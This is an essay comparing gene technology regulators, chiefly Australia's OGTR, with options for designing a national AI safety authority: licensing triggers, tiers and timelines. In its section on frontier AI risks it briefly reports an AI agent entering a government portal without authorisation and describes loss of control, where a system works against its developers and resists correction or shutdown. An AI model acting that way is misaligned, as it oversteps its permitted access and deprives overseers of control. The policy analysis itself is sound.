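# Lessons from gene technology regulators for designing a national AI safety authority

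## What gene technology regulators are and why AI policy looks to them

A gene technology regulator is a public body that decides who may make, keep, grow or release genetically modified organisms, and on what conditions. Governments began to build such oversight in the 1970s, when scientists had just learned to move genes between species and nobody was sure how dangerous the results might be. Governments are now similarly uncertain about the most capable AI systems, and some scholars have proposed copying the gene regulators. Australia is a natural place to examine the idea because it has had a dedicated gene technology regulator since 2001, and its government announced plans for an AI safety regulator in November 2026.

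Gene technology is the set of techniques for changing an organism's genes directly in the laboratory rather than through breeding. A scientist can add a gene from another species, remove a gene, or turn a gene's activity up or down. The result is a genetically modified organism (GMO), such as a cotton plant with a bacterial gene for an insect-killing protein, or a disabled virus that carries a working gene into a patient's cells. Australian law also treats any descendant that inherits the change as a GMO, which matters because a harmful organism could reproduce and spread long after its maker had lost track of it.

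*Australia's gene technology regulatory system*, from the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator (OGTR), which supports Australia's regulator, lists the public's worries about genetically modified organisms (GMOs). They include allergic reactions to modified food, crops hardy enough to become weeds, farm animals that escape and turn feral, insect-resistant plants that kill butterflies as well as pests, and long-term effects that nobody could reverse once a GMO was in wide use. The list also includes contamination of organic crops, which is as much a worry about farmers' livelihoods as about safety. Regulators have never found it easy to decide how such concerns fit into their work.

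### Asilomar and the first rules

The earliest fears were about laboratory work. Molecular biologists had started to join DNA from different sources ("recombinant DNA") and copy it inside bacteria, often *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Some of the DNA they wanted to copy came from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours. Scientists worried about what a modified bacterium might do if it escaped and settled in a person. They discussed the problem at a research conference in June 1973, and a public letter followed. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* recounts that the biochemist Paul Berg then led a National Academy of Sciences committee, which in April 1974 recommended a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments. It also recommended an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, and an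 international meeting.

That meeting brought scientists, policymakers and journalists to Asilomar, in Pacific Grove, California, in February 1975. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the sessions as contentious and gruelling. In their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded that most of the work should go ahead, provided that researchers built containment into the design of each experiment and matched the strength of that containment to the estimated risk.

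They described four levels of containment. At the lowest, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. The highest required air locks, negative air pressure, showers on the way out, and treatment of exhaust air and waste. They also wanted biological barriers, meaning bacteria unable to survive outside the laboratory and carrier DNA that could multiply only inside those bacteria. They deferred experiments that would copy DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or DNA that contained toxin genes, and experiments that would grow more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

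Berg and colleagues admitted that their risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They proposed to start strict, adjust in either direction as evidence came in, and meet regularly to reassess. This approach is probably the most durable idea to come out of Asilomar.

The Asilomar conference statement bound nobody. Its signatories asked scientists to treat it as a guide until national bodies wrote proper codes. The NIH's new advisory committee met immediately afterwards and recommended that the agency adopt the conference's proposals as guidelines. The NIH issued formal guidelines in 1976, which bound laboratories that took NIH money but left private companies largely uncovered. Critics have also complained that the scientists treated risk as a purely technical matter, and most of the people who judged the hazards wanted to do the experiments. Berg and colleagues themselves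 expected more serious problems once industry, medicine and agriculture took up the technique on a large scale. When that began to happen, governments needed rules with wider reach.

### Three ways to organise oversight

Australia gave the decision to one independent official, the Gene Technology Regulator, supported by the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator (OGTR). The Gene Technology Act 2000, in force since June 2001, created the role. Making, breeding, supplying or possessing a GMO is illegal unless the activity fits a category that the law allows, and the riskier categories need a licence. Before issuing a licence, the Regulator prepares a risk assessment and risk management plan, which sets out what could go wrong and which licence conditions would prevent it. Even this dedicated regulator shares oversight with several sector regulators. The food, medicines and pesticides regulators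 still deal with modified products in their fields, and according to the OGTR, the Regulator must consult them on every application to release a GMO into the environment.

In the European Union, scientists assess the risks of genetically modified food and animal feed, and politicians decide whether to authorise the products. Under Regulation 1829/2003, the European Food Safety Authority first evaluates the risks to human health, animal health and the environment. EUbusiness, a news service on EU affairs, reports that the European Commission then uses that assessment to propose a decision to the member states. A product cannot be authorised without a positive risk assessment, and an authorisation lasts ten years before it needs renewal, according to the Food Safety Authority of Ireland in *EU Authorisation of GM Food*. Since 2015, a directive included in the European Commission's list of GMO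 laws has let member states restrict or ban growing GMOs on their own territory.

The United States divided the regulation of gene technology among agencies that already had relevant powers, instead of creating a new regulator. It did this through a 1986 White House policy, the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. The Department of Agriculture looks for harm to plants and farming, the Environmental Protection Agency handles pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration covers food and medicines. A maize plant that makes its own insecticide can therefore fall under all three. Officials reasoned that a modified tomato or drug poses the same kinds of risk as any other, so existing law should be enough.

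### Frontier AI models and the bodies that test them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write prose and software, answer biology questions and, when it runs as an "agent", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government uses a similar definition, the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. Such a definition is awkward to write into law because this year's frontier model is an ordinary one next year, even though its abilities have not changed. A modified cotton plant, by contrast, remains a genetically modified organism (GMO) for as long as it keeps the modification.

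One danger is deliberate misuse. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help an attacker break into a hospital or a power grid, and one that knows a lot of biology might help someone with little training make a pathogen. AI can also cause harm by accident. An agent can misread its instructions or pursue them by harmful means, and in June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics without authorisation. The gravest worry, and the hardest to quantify, is loss of control, in which a system works against its developers' intentions and people can no longer correct it or shut it down.

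AI development partly resembles the work in the laboratories of 1975. Developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do until they have trained and tested it. Once someone leaks a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), others can easily make unlimited copies, which is the nearest thing in AI to an organism breeding in the wild. The analogy is weaker on misuse, because Berg and colleagues wrote about accidental escape and did not discuss deliberate use of the new techniques to do harm.

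Several governments first responded to these risks with an AI safety institute, a public body that tests models and gives advice. Australia announced its institute in November 2025. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the ministers Ayres and Charlton said it would evaluate emerging capabilities, share information, publish research and advise on where legislation might need updating. They also promised it the means to ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law, but did not announce any power to license a model, block one or fine its developer. Such an institute can report publicly that a model is dangerous, whereas the Gene Technology Regulator can refuse a licence, which makes it illegal to go ahead with the activity. Australia's planned AI regulator would be somewhat closer to the Gene Technology Regulator, with legislated standards and financial penalties.

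### The case for copying the Australian scheme

Using biotechnology as a precedent for AI regulation does not require creating a new agency. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), a working paper from George Washington University, examines biotechnology alongside commercial flight and the internet, and allows that existing powers could deal with at least some of AI's risks. Two Australian legal scholars, Julia Powles and Haris Yusoff, argue most firmly for a dedicated body modelled on gene technology regulation.

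*Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* (Powles and Yusoff, 2024) responded to a government proposal, made the month before, for "mandatory guardrails" on AI in high-risk settings. Developers would have judged for themselves whether their systems were high-risk, and those with high-risk systems would mostly have had to show only that they had suitable internal processes. Powles and Yusoff objected that nobody outside the company would be able to check the judgement, refuse permission or give redress. They argued that Australia already had a better model in its regulation of gene technology, and credited its success to a single mission, structured expert advice and continuous public input. *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (Yusoff, 2025) developed the case at length by comparing the Gene Technology Act with the EU's AI Act, a general law that sorts AI systems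 into tiers of risk.

The sole object of Australia's Gene Technology Act is to protect people's health and safety and the environment, and the Regulator does not count a GMO's usefulness or economic value in its favour at any stage of the risk analysis. The AI Act also aims to protect, but its drafters added the aims of promoting innovation and the uptake of AI. Yusoff sees the effect in the Act's "minimal risk" tier, which carries no obligations because legislators decided in advance that the benefits of such systems outweighed whatever small risk they posed. Under Australia's law, by contrast, every dealing with a GMO is unlawful unless some part of the scheme permits it, and even the routine laboratory work on the "exempt" list has conditions attached.

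An agency with a duty to promote an industry has a standing reason to go easy on it, which is a strong argument for giving a regulator a single mission. But someone still has to weigh the technology's benefits if the regulator is not allowed to consider them. In Australia, ministers set the policy for the scheme and other regulators handle the products. A single-mission AI authority would need similar bodies around it, or it would come under pressure to weigh the benefits informally.

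The Regulator gets advice through several channels, which the law keeps separate. When preparing a risk plan, it must consult the Gene Technology Technical Advisory Committee, whose members include immunologists, molecular biologists and crop scientists, together with a layperson and a member of the ethics committee. The technical committee has met more than 80 times and issues a public communiqué after each meeting. Consulting the Ethics and Community Consultative Committee is optional. That committee has met 18 times since 2008, mostly on general questions such as consent and privacy. Federal, state and territory ministers oversee the scheme as a whole but take no part in individual assessments. Powles and Yusoff believe that this structure shields the Regulator's judgement from politicians and corporate lobbyists. Under the AI Act, by contrast, companies that provide AI systems decide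 which tier their systems belong in and do much of the assessment. Yusoff grants that these companies know their products best, but says that they are neither independent nor suited to judging harm to others.

Institutional biosafety committees sit inside the universities and companies that work with GMOs. Powles and Yusoff are right that every dealing with gene technology must have approval, but the committees do more of the work than their argument suggests. By Yusoff's own figures, the Regulator has assessed 944 applications in the two main licence streams since 2001, while there have been just under 15,000 "notifiable low-risk" projects, or about sixteen for every licence application. The committees, of which there are now 231, have handled most of that low-risk work. The scheme therefore depends heavily on people who work for the regulated organisations, which looks a little like the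 self-assessment that the two scholars dislike in AI policy. But the Regulator accredits the organisations, reviews which kinds of work count as low-risk, expects at least one outsider on each committee, and collects annual reports backed by inspections and spot checks. For AI, the more useful lesson may be that internal review can work when someone outside the company controls its terms.

The Regulator must open the draft plan for public comment before approving a release into the environment. These plans are 40 to 80 pages long, and the final versions go on the Regulator's website with the conditions and reasons. The OGTR also commissions regular surveys of attitudes to gene technology, and governments must review the whole scheme at least every five years. The review that began in 2017 drew nearly 160 submissions. Powles and Yusoff contrast this with AI, where the public has had no meaningful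 chance to agree or object to the use of its work as training material or to the resulting systems.

In 2024 Powles and Yusoff wrote that regulating a promising technology until it has a record of safe use does not stop innovation but "saves it". A year later Yusoff conceded that the same protective approach, applied to AI, "would likely curb innovation and uptake", because it complicates decisions. He still defends the approach, arguing that a government that wants AI law founded on people's rights must put protection ahead of industry's interests, and that the scheme can loosen as experience builds up. In 2011, for example, a reform removed the licence requirement from many clinical trials of modified cell therapies and left them to biosafety committees. Experts have called this change instrumental in attracting trials to Australia. The reform shows that a strict scheme can be relaxed,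 but it is also evidence that the licence had been keeping trials away, which makes Yusoff's later position easier to believe than his earlier one.

The 2025 article is also limited by its focus on health. Yusoff discusses tools that diagnose disease, advise clinicians, predict hospital readmissions or set insurance prices, and the harms that most concern him are biased data, unequal treatment and wrong entries in patient records. He mentions frontier models mainly as components of these tools. His answer to the problem of scale is hospital review committees modelled on biosafety committees. Scale should be less of an obstacle for frontier models, since only a few companies build them. It is harder to tell whether a scheme that has dealt mostly with laboratory work, crops and medical trials offers many lessons for cyberattacks or loss of control, and neither Powles nor Yusoff tries to show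 that it does.

The analogy therefore leaves open several choices about how to design an AI authority. A government first has to decide whether to give the work to one new body, as Australia did for gene technology, or divide it among its existing regulators of medicines, banking, communications and security. Legislators then have to decide whether to regulate the technique of training a large model, the finished product or the company behind it. If the authority issues licences, it has to do so quickly enough for an industry that releases new models several times a year, and it has to make decisions about harms that nobody has yet observed. It will need advisers, though many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them. It will also need public trust in its decisions, ministers who either accept those decisions or openly overrule them, a way to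 learn that an approved model has gone wrong, and penalties large enough to matter to very rich companies.

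## Whether to regulate the technique, the product or the company

Every licensing law needs a trigger, the fact that brings an activity under the law. Gene technology laws use two main kinds. A process trigger covers an organism because of how someone made it, even if it looks harmless. A product trigger covers an organism because of what it is or does, so a plant with a new and possibly risky trait needs an assessment even if a breeder got it by ordinary crossing. Australia and the European Union have process triggers, and Canada is the usual example of a product trigger.

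Australia's trigger for regulation is very wide. The Gene Technology Act defines gene technology as "any technique for the modification of genes or other genetic material" (quoted in Yusoff). Parliament excluded sexual reproduction and let the government exclude other techniques by regulation. The Australian Government's *Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2025) lists those techniques, along with organisms that always count as GMOs and organisms that never do. Governments have revised these lists several times without changing the Act's broad definition.

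Australia's process trigger only determines who has to apply for a licence. Once an activity needs one, the Regulator has to study the organism itself: what its parent was like, what the modification does to it, how far it might spread, and whether it could poison or infect anything. A fairly crude trigger can therefore be good enough, provided that it does not let dangerous cases through without assessment.

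### One crop, three methods

Suppose a seed company wants an oilseed crop that survives a herbicide. One common group of herbicides kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make amino acids. Changing a single DNA letter in the gene for that enzyme can stop the herbicide from binding while the enzyme keeps working. The old way to get that change is to soak seeds in a chemical that damages DNA at random, grow thousands of plants, spray them with the herbicide and keep the survivors.

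Gene editing is more direct. An enzyme such as CRISPR/Cas9 cuts the DNA at a chosen spot, and the cell repairs the cut, often dropping or adding a few letters. If the scientist also supplies a DNA template with the desired sequence, the cell can copy it and make the exact change. The company could instead insert a gene from another species for a version of the enzyme the herbicide targets, one that the herbicide cannot block.

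All these crops raise similar worries in the field, because pollen may carry the tolerance to weedy relatives and farmers may spray more. But a company that wants to plant them outdoors faces very different legal rules depending on the crop.

| Source of the tolerance | Australia | European Union | United States (Department of Agriculture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mutation | Outside the scheme | GMO, but exempt | Outside the rules |
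| Gene editing without a template | Not a GMO | GMO, needs authorisation | Usually outside the rules |
| Gene editing with a template | GMO, needs a licence | GMO, needs authorisation | Usually outside the rules |
| Foreign gene | GMO, needs a licence | GMO, needs authorisation | Inside the rules if plant-pest DNA is involved |

Australia's regulations list chemical mutation among the techniques that are not gene technology. They cover gene editing if a template guides the DNA repair, but not if the repair is unguided. According to the OGTR's *Overview* (2021), the method is central, and neither the number of changed letters nor the presence of the same sequence in related plants is a deciding factor. In practice, most edited versions of the herbicide-tolerant crop would be regulated, because unguided repair is an unreliable way to make one exact letter change. The company could plant its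 chemically mutated crop without a licence, but would need one for a template-edited crop with the identical change.

The EU's 2001 directive on releasing GMOs counts mutated plants as GMOs but exempts them from its rules. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether the exemption covered gene-edited plants, since editing also causes mutations and need not add foreign DNA. The judges held that it covered only methods with a long safety record, so edited plants need full authorisation. Many plant scientists thought this was backwards, because chemical mutation scatters changes across the genome while editing makes one or a few. But the legislators had based the exemption on experience, which is a reasonable requirement for a new technique.

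US policy holds that regulation should depend on the product rather than the method, yet the Department of Agriculture's rule depends largely on what was used to make the plant. It covers an engineered plant if the plant or the organism that delivered the inserted DNA is a plant pest, or if the DNA comes from one. Genetic engineers have often used *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants, to carry genes into crops, so many engineered crops came under the rule. The delivery method has little to do with whether a herbicide-tolerant crop will become a weed.

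According to Agri-Pulse's *Side by Side Intl Gene Editing Regulatory Approaches*, Argentina, Chile and Brazil decide case by case whether a plant contains a new combination of DNA, and they treat small template-guided edits as non-GMO. For every version in the table, Canada would ask whether the tolerance is a new trait.

### How the definitions aged

Australia's original list of exclusions, from 2001, covered mutant organisms if the mutation "did not involve the introduction of any foreign nucleic acid". This was clear enough when mutations were made with chemicals or radiation. Conventus Law (2019) explained that gene editing made the wording ambiguous, because it can deliberately change a plant without adding foreign DNA. The Regulator opened a review in October 2016. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2019) records 740 submissions on a discussion paper and 450 on the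 proposals that followed. The federal, state and territory ministers approved the resulting changes, which took effect in October 2019 and excluded organisms edited without a DNA template from regulation, but not those edited with one.

The new line was complicated from the start. If a scientist inserts the gene for the cutting enzyme into a plant's own DNA, that plant is a GMO, but its offspring are not if they inherit the edit without the enzyme gene. The line also began to go out of date in the month the exclusion took effect, when prime editing appeared in print. Prime editors and base editors are newer tools that use a disabled form of Cas9 joined to other enzymes to make precise small changes. The OGTR treats organisms changed by these tools as GMOs because the exclusion applies only to enzymes that cut DNA.

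The Australian Greens tried to overturn the change in the Senate in November 2019. They argued that organic farmers would find it harder to guarantee GMO-free produce, and that the Regulator had consulted on technical and health questions but neglected the markets farmers sell into. The National Farmers' Federation's *Technical Review of the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* supported the effort to clarify which organisms counted as GMOs. The Senate rejected the Greens' motion.

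Yusoff writes that after further public pressure the government repealed the deregulating item a year later. But that item, which excludes unguided edits, was still in the Regulations in force in February 2025, as item 4 of Schedule 1. The government did repeal one provision in October 2020, but it had scheduled that repeal in the 2019 amendments, as the end of a transition period. The provision was probably the old exclusion for mutants without foreign DNA, which is no longer in the list. If so, the repeal tightened the rules by removing wording that a developer could have used to claim that template-guided edits were exempt. Yusoff is a careful legal scholar and evidently mistook one repeal for the other, which suggests that the lists are hard to follow.

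Australia now has two definitions of genetic modification. In June 2025 the board of Food Standards Australia New Zealand replaced its process-based definition of genetically modified food. The new test is whether the organism contains novel DNA, according to ISAAA's *FSANZ Board Approves Updated Definition of Gene Technology and New Breeding Techniques* (2025). The Gene Technology Regulator could therefore treat a crop with one template-guided change to a DNA letter as a GMO, while the food regulator would probably treat it as ordinary food. The Australian Department of Health's *Proposed changes to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* would narrow the gap by letting certain gene-edited plants onto the GMO Register, a list of approved activities that need no licence.

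The EU could not adjust its exemption as easily, because it was part of the directive and the court had settled its meaning. Member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement on a new law only in December 2025, more than seven years after the ruling. The law would treat plants with a limited number of edits much like conventional ones. But the negotiators excluded herbicide-tolerant plants from this category, so the edited crop in the example would still need authorisation. The 2018 ruling continues to govern edited crops until the law applies, after a transition period of about two years. The new scheme combines the two kinds of trigger, since the method and size of the change determine whether a plant is eligible for lighter treatment, and its trait can still disqualify it.

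The American trigger for regulation held up worst as techniques changed. A company could coat tiny metal particles with a gene, shoot them into plant cells, use no DNA from any plant pest, and so stay outside the Department of Agriculture's rule. Its plant could have the same trait, and pose the same risk to neighbouring fields, as one that needed a permit. From about 2011, companies asked the department to confirm that particular plants were outside the rule, and it often did. The department rewrote the rule in 2020 to focus more on traits and to exempt some edits that conventional breeding could achieve. A federal court struck down the new rule in December 2024, which restored the old one.

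Legal scholars use the term "perverse innovation" for this kind of redesign, in which a developer changes a product to escape a legal definition without making it safer. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on legal rules that rely on poor stand-ins for their purpose, gives an example from arms control. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then used a system that put missiles on an orbital path but brought them down before they completed a circuit, which was technically legal.

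A definition can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. The US Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 with digital tape recorders in mind, and its definition of digital recordings left out computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the device fell outside the Act because it copied music from a computer.

### Compute, capability and company size

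For frontier AI models, the closest thing to a process trigger is a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training that modifies the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure.

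Yusoff classes the AI Act as a law with a product trigger because most of its duties apply when a company wants to put a system on the market. This describes the Act's rules for tools in fields such as health care well. It fits the rules for general-purpose models less well, since a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training is finished.

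The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer has to plan and pay for a large training run in advance, so a regulator can know that a powerful model is coming before anyone can test it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that compute is also easier to define and measure than the alternatives, but objects that it is a poor proxy for many of the harms that different uses of a model could cause. This objection is serious if the threshold decides what a company may do, but weaker if it only decides whom the regulator should examine.

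The main way round a compute threshold is to get capability from computing that does not count towards it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model trained to reason before answering. It performed better when it had more time to think, which uses compute after training is over. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, just as MP3 players were not designed to defeat the 1992 Act.

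Even how to count training compute is open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute that one model uses to write training data for another, or the compute lost in a failed run that has to be restarted. If a model keeps learning after release, its training may never end. A company near the threshold would have an incentive to choose the counting method that kept it below, and regulators would then have to audit its training. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models, which take up the regulator's time.

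A capability trigger is closer to a product trigger. The law would apply to a model of any size that could, for example, give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. This is the most direct approach, and it would cover a small dangerous model that a compute threshold misses. It is hard to apply, because somebody has to measure the capability before knowing whether the law covers the model. Wang and colleagues explain that testers of a single-purpose system can compare its answers with known correct ones for a defined task, but a general-purpose model has no single task. Testers instead use sets of sample questions, which often look little like the work that people actually give the model. Results also depend on the software around the model and on how much time it is given to reason.

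Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a capability trigger gives developers a reason to avoid investigating or disclosing dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. This would be especially damaging now, when governments learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies' own tests. The problem mostly goes away if the law requires testing from developers already covered by some other trigger. Australia's gene law has the same arrangement, with a process trigger that determines what the law covers, followed by an examination of the organism's properties.

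Ball and Ramakrishnan propose an entity trigger, which depends on the company. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks, whose products change constantly and can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become riskier because of something the company does after the pill leaves the factory. On this view, some of the gravest risks are not tied to any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or combine two models that are not very dangerous alone.

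Under an entity trigger, lawyers also don't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. A covered company could report regularly on the capabilities and risks of everything it trains, stores or deploys.

The most obvious way to evade an entity trigger is to divide the spending among several companies, each below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for firms under common control, and that so few companies build frontier models that a sham split would stand out. But they admit that they do not have "any very good answer" to dangerous models from developers behind the frontier. Someone who downloads a powerful open model and strips out its safeguards, for example, spends almost nothing and so stays below the limit. An entity trigger therefore works well for supervising the leading companies but poorly for controlling dangerous capabilities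 once they have spread.

California and New York have adopted a mixture. They use compute to identify frontier developers, and California puts its heaviest duties, including a published safety framework, on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York also uses that revenue figure. The combination protects small firms, but revenue is a worse test than spending because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet on sale could train a frontier model and still escape the heaviest duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

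### A wide definition with movable exemptions

The gene technology record does not clearly favour either process or product triggers, but it does support a wide definition in the statute, with exemptions that the government can change by regulation. Under a narrow definition like the American plant-pest rule, a developer who finds a gap is outside the law until someone rewrites it. A wide definition covers new techniques from the start, and the regulator can exempt them when there is evidence that they are safe. If an exemption proves too generous, the government can withdraw it without a new Act.

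Australia took three years to change its rules on gene editing by regulation, but changes to the Act itself have taken much longer. The review that recommended them reported in 2018, and the Australian Department of Health's *Gene Technology Amendment Regulations* (2026) shows that drafting of the bill began only in 2022. According to the National Gene Technology Scheme's *Proposed amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001*, the government still had to finish the bill and introduce it into Parliament after a consultation that closed in May 2026.

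For AI, such a statute might broadly cover the development of general-purpose models and let regulations exempt developers below certain levels of compute and spending. Using both tests would close some of the gaps in each. For example, a developer might fall below the compute level by shifting its work to a later stage, but its spending would still make it subject to the statute. The regulator would need power to withdraw the exemption from a smaller developer whose model showed a dangerous capability. The EU has gone some way towards this. The Commission can change the compute figure without a new Act, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The provider of a model above the figure can argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

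This flexibility has a drawback, because every change to the exemptions helps some groups and hurts others. Organic farmers objected in 2019 when the government let some gene-edited organisms out of the scheme. CropLife Australia (2026), which represents pesticide and crop biotechnology companies, complained instead of a "gradual expansion of regulatory scope over time" and asked for more precise, codified rules. The pending reforms would move more detail out of the Act, into regulations and into rules that the Regulator could make alone. An AI authority with that power could keep up with the technology better than a legislature, but companies would constantly lobby it about what the rules should cover.

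Australia has given long notice when reclassifying gene technology. When the 2019 changes moved some work into a stricter category, people already doing it had a year to stop or get the right approval. A 2025 change that could bring some microorganisms under the legal definition of a GMO also came with a twelve-month delay. A year is reasonable for a laboratory redoing its paperwork, but a frontier developer can release several models in that time. An AI authority would have to give much shorter notice, at least for dangerous capabilities, and companies that had already paid for a training run would have good reason to complain.

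## How licensing works and how fast it can move

Australia defines gene technology so broadly that the law covers a great deal of harmless laboratory work. If the Regulator had to study every project, a dangerous one would wait in the same queue as a student's routine experiment. The Gene Technology Act therefore sorts work into tiers, which differ in who decides and how long the applicant may have to wait.

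### Who decides at each tier

| Tier | Typical work | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Standard laboratory methods | Nobody case by case; the Regulations list it | None |
| Notifiable low-risk | Most other laboratory research | Institutional biosafety committee | None |
| Licence for contained work | Research on toxins, many gene therapy trials | Regulator | 90 working days |
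| Licence for a limited release | Field trials, some vaccine trials | Regulator | 150 working days, or 170 if the risk is significant |
| Licence for a commercial release | Crops and vaccines for sale | Regulator | 255 working days |

The time limits come from OGTR's *Operations of the Gene Technology Regulator Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). They exclude time the Regulator spends waiting for information from the applicant, so a decision can take longer than the limit.

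Exempt work needs no permission as long as the organism stays in the laboratory. For notifiable low-risk work, the organisation's own biosafety committee must confirm that the project belongs to a class the Regulations already list as low-risk, but it does not reassess the risk. The project can run for up to five years before the committee has to look at it again. This tier does not need the Regulator's approval, although Yusoff writes that every kind of dealing does. The Regulator learns of low-risk projects from a notification due by 30 September after the financial year in which the committee cleared them. A project cleared in early July can therefore run for almost fifteen months before the Regulator knows it exists.

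Licences for contained work cover projects that are not on the low-risk list but do not involve releasing the organism. In 2024–25, for example, the Regulator licensed the University of Melbourne to study gene drives, which are genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance would carry them, in the malaria parasite. A gene therapy trial counts as contained if the patient is unlikely to shed the modified virus, and as a release if shedding is possible or probable. The Regulator must consult the public on every release but not on contained work, which helps to explain why licences for contained work have a shorter time limit.

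Developers usually work up through the tiers. *Regulation of GM Organisms for Invasive Species Control* describes how they use data from contained research or from releases abroad to support an application for a small, short trial, and how the researchers remove the organism when the trial ends. The Regulator can vary the conditions of a contained-work licence but cannot turn it into permission to release, so a developer who wants to release the organism has to apply again.

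Australia approves the organisation, the laboratory and the project separately. An organisation that wants to do licensed work must be accredited, which requires access to a properly run biosafety committee. The Regulator certifies laboratories at one of four containment levels, and the most secure laboratories generally have to requalify every three years, after an inspection. This system suggests that an AI safety authority could license both developers and models, though these can look like rival options.

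In an emergency, such as an outbreak of disease, the minister decides instead of the Regulator. The Regulator advises the minister on risk, and other agencies advise on the threat and on how useful the GMO would be against it. This is the only part of the scheme where usefulness counts in an organism's favour. The permission lasts up to six months unless the minister extends it. *20 Years of Legislation* (O'Sullivan, Philips and colleagues, 2022), a review co-written by staff of the Regulator's office, reports that ministers had used the power only twice by April 2022, both times for horse influenza vaccines in 2007–08.

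Even the COVID-19 vaccines did not need the emergency power. AstraZeneca's vaccine contains a modified virus and so needed a licence, but the Regulator's office sped up its assessment to finish no later than the medicines regulator. Pfizer's vaccine needed no gene technology licence because it contains messenger RNA, which cannot replicate and is not a GMO under the scheme.

The Act also provides for people who acquire a GMO by accident, perhaps in a shipment of seed. Even destroying the organism requires authorisation, so the Regulator can give them a temporary licence, for up to a year, to dispose of it. In 2024–25 it issued two, which covered anyone who had accidentally acquired modified maize or soybean. An AI law that banned possessing certain models without permission would need a similar provision, for instance for a cloud company that discovers stolen weights on its servers.

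### A purple tomato

The Australian company All Aussie Avocados wanted to grow and sell a purple tomato. Two genes from the garden snapdragon switch on purple pigments in the ripening fruit. Nobody had grown the plant in Australia, but American gardeners had been able to buy the seed since 2024. The public record of the application starts in May 2025 with OGTR's *Notification of Receipt of Application* (2025).

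Because the company wanted a commercial release, the Regulator had to consult twice. According to OGTR's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan for DIR 218* (2026), the office first consulted the technical advisory committee, the states and territories, other federal agencies, the environment minister and every local council in Australia, before it had drafted the plan. It then consulted all of these and the public on the draft. This second round ran from 8 September to 3 November, according to OGTR's *DIR-218 Commercial release of tomato genetically modified for purple fruit colour* (2025), and drew fifteen public submissions.

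The final plan rated the risks as negligible, mainly because the new proteins are unlikely to be toxic or cause allergies, and tomatoes are not weedy. The Regulator did not take into account the company's suggestion that the pigments might be good for people's health.

The Regulator issued the licence on 6 January 2026. Because the risk was negligible, it imposed only general conditions, with no special measures such as fences or buffer zones. The company must remain a suitable licence holder, accept audits and monitoring, and report any unintended effects. Another condition provides for a review after release to check whether the plan's findings hold up. The food regulator had approved the tomato in October, and OGTR's *Notification of Decision on Application* (2026) adds that the company also needed the agriculture department's approval.

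The tomato took about eight months to go from notice to licence, against a legal limit of roughly a year. Such a deadline probably helps to prevent delays like that of the modified salmon, which waited some two decades for American approval. But the tomato was an easy case, because it was a familiar crop with a harmless-looking change and the United States had already let it onto the market. An application for a new frontier model would rarely have any of these advantages.

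### How much work the system handles

By 30 June 2025 the Regulator had received 948 applications for the two main kinds of licence, 734 for contained work and 214 for release. It had approved 773 and refused or stopped considering only ten, and applicants had withdrawn 138. Organisations had also notified it of 15,014 low-risk projects.

So few refusals could mean the Regulator is lenient, but there are other explanations. The applicant's own biosafety committee reviews each application first, some withdrawn applications may have been weak, and the Regulator can often deal with a risk by adding a condition. A frontier AI authority would probably have a similar record. Its influence would then depend mostly on its conditions and on what developers did to prepare for its questions.

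In 2024–25 the Regulator issued 44 licences, up from 32 the year before, and nearly half were for clinical trials. It made every licence decision within the statutory time limit. Its office had 54 staff, who also certified laboratories, inspected sites and processed hundreds of changes to existing approvals. At the end of the year, 3,077 low-risk projects were active and 221 organisations held accreditation.

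Funding has not kept up with the workload. OGTR's *Cost Recovery and Sustainable Funding of the Gene Technology Regulatory Scheme* (2026) announces an extra $6.8 million over four years from July 2026, and $1.7 million a year after that. This is the first increase in the office's base funding since 2002, although applications have become more numerous and more complex over that period.

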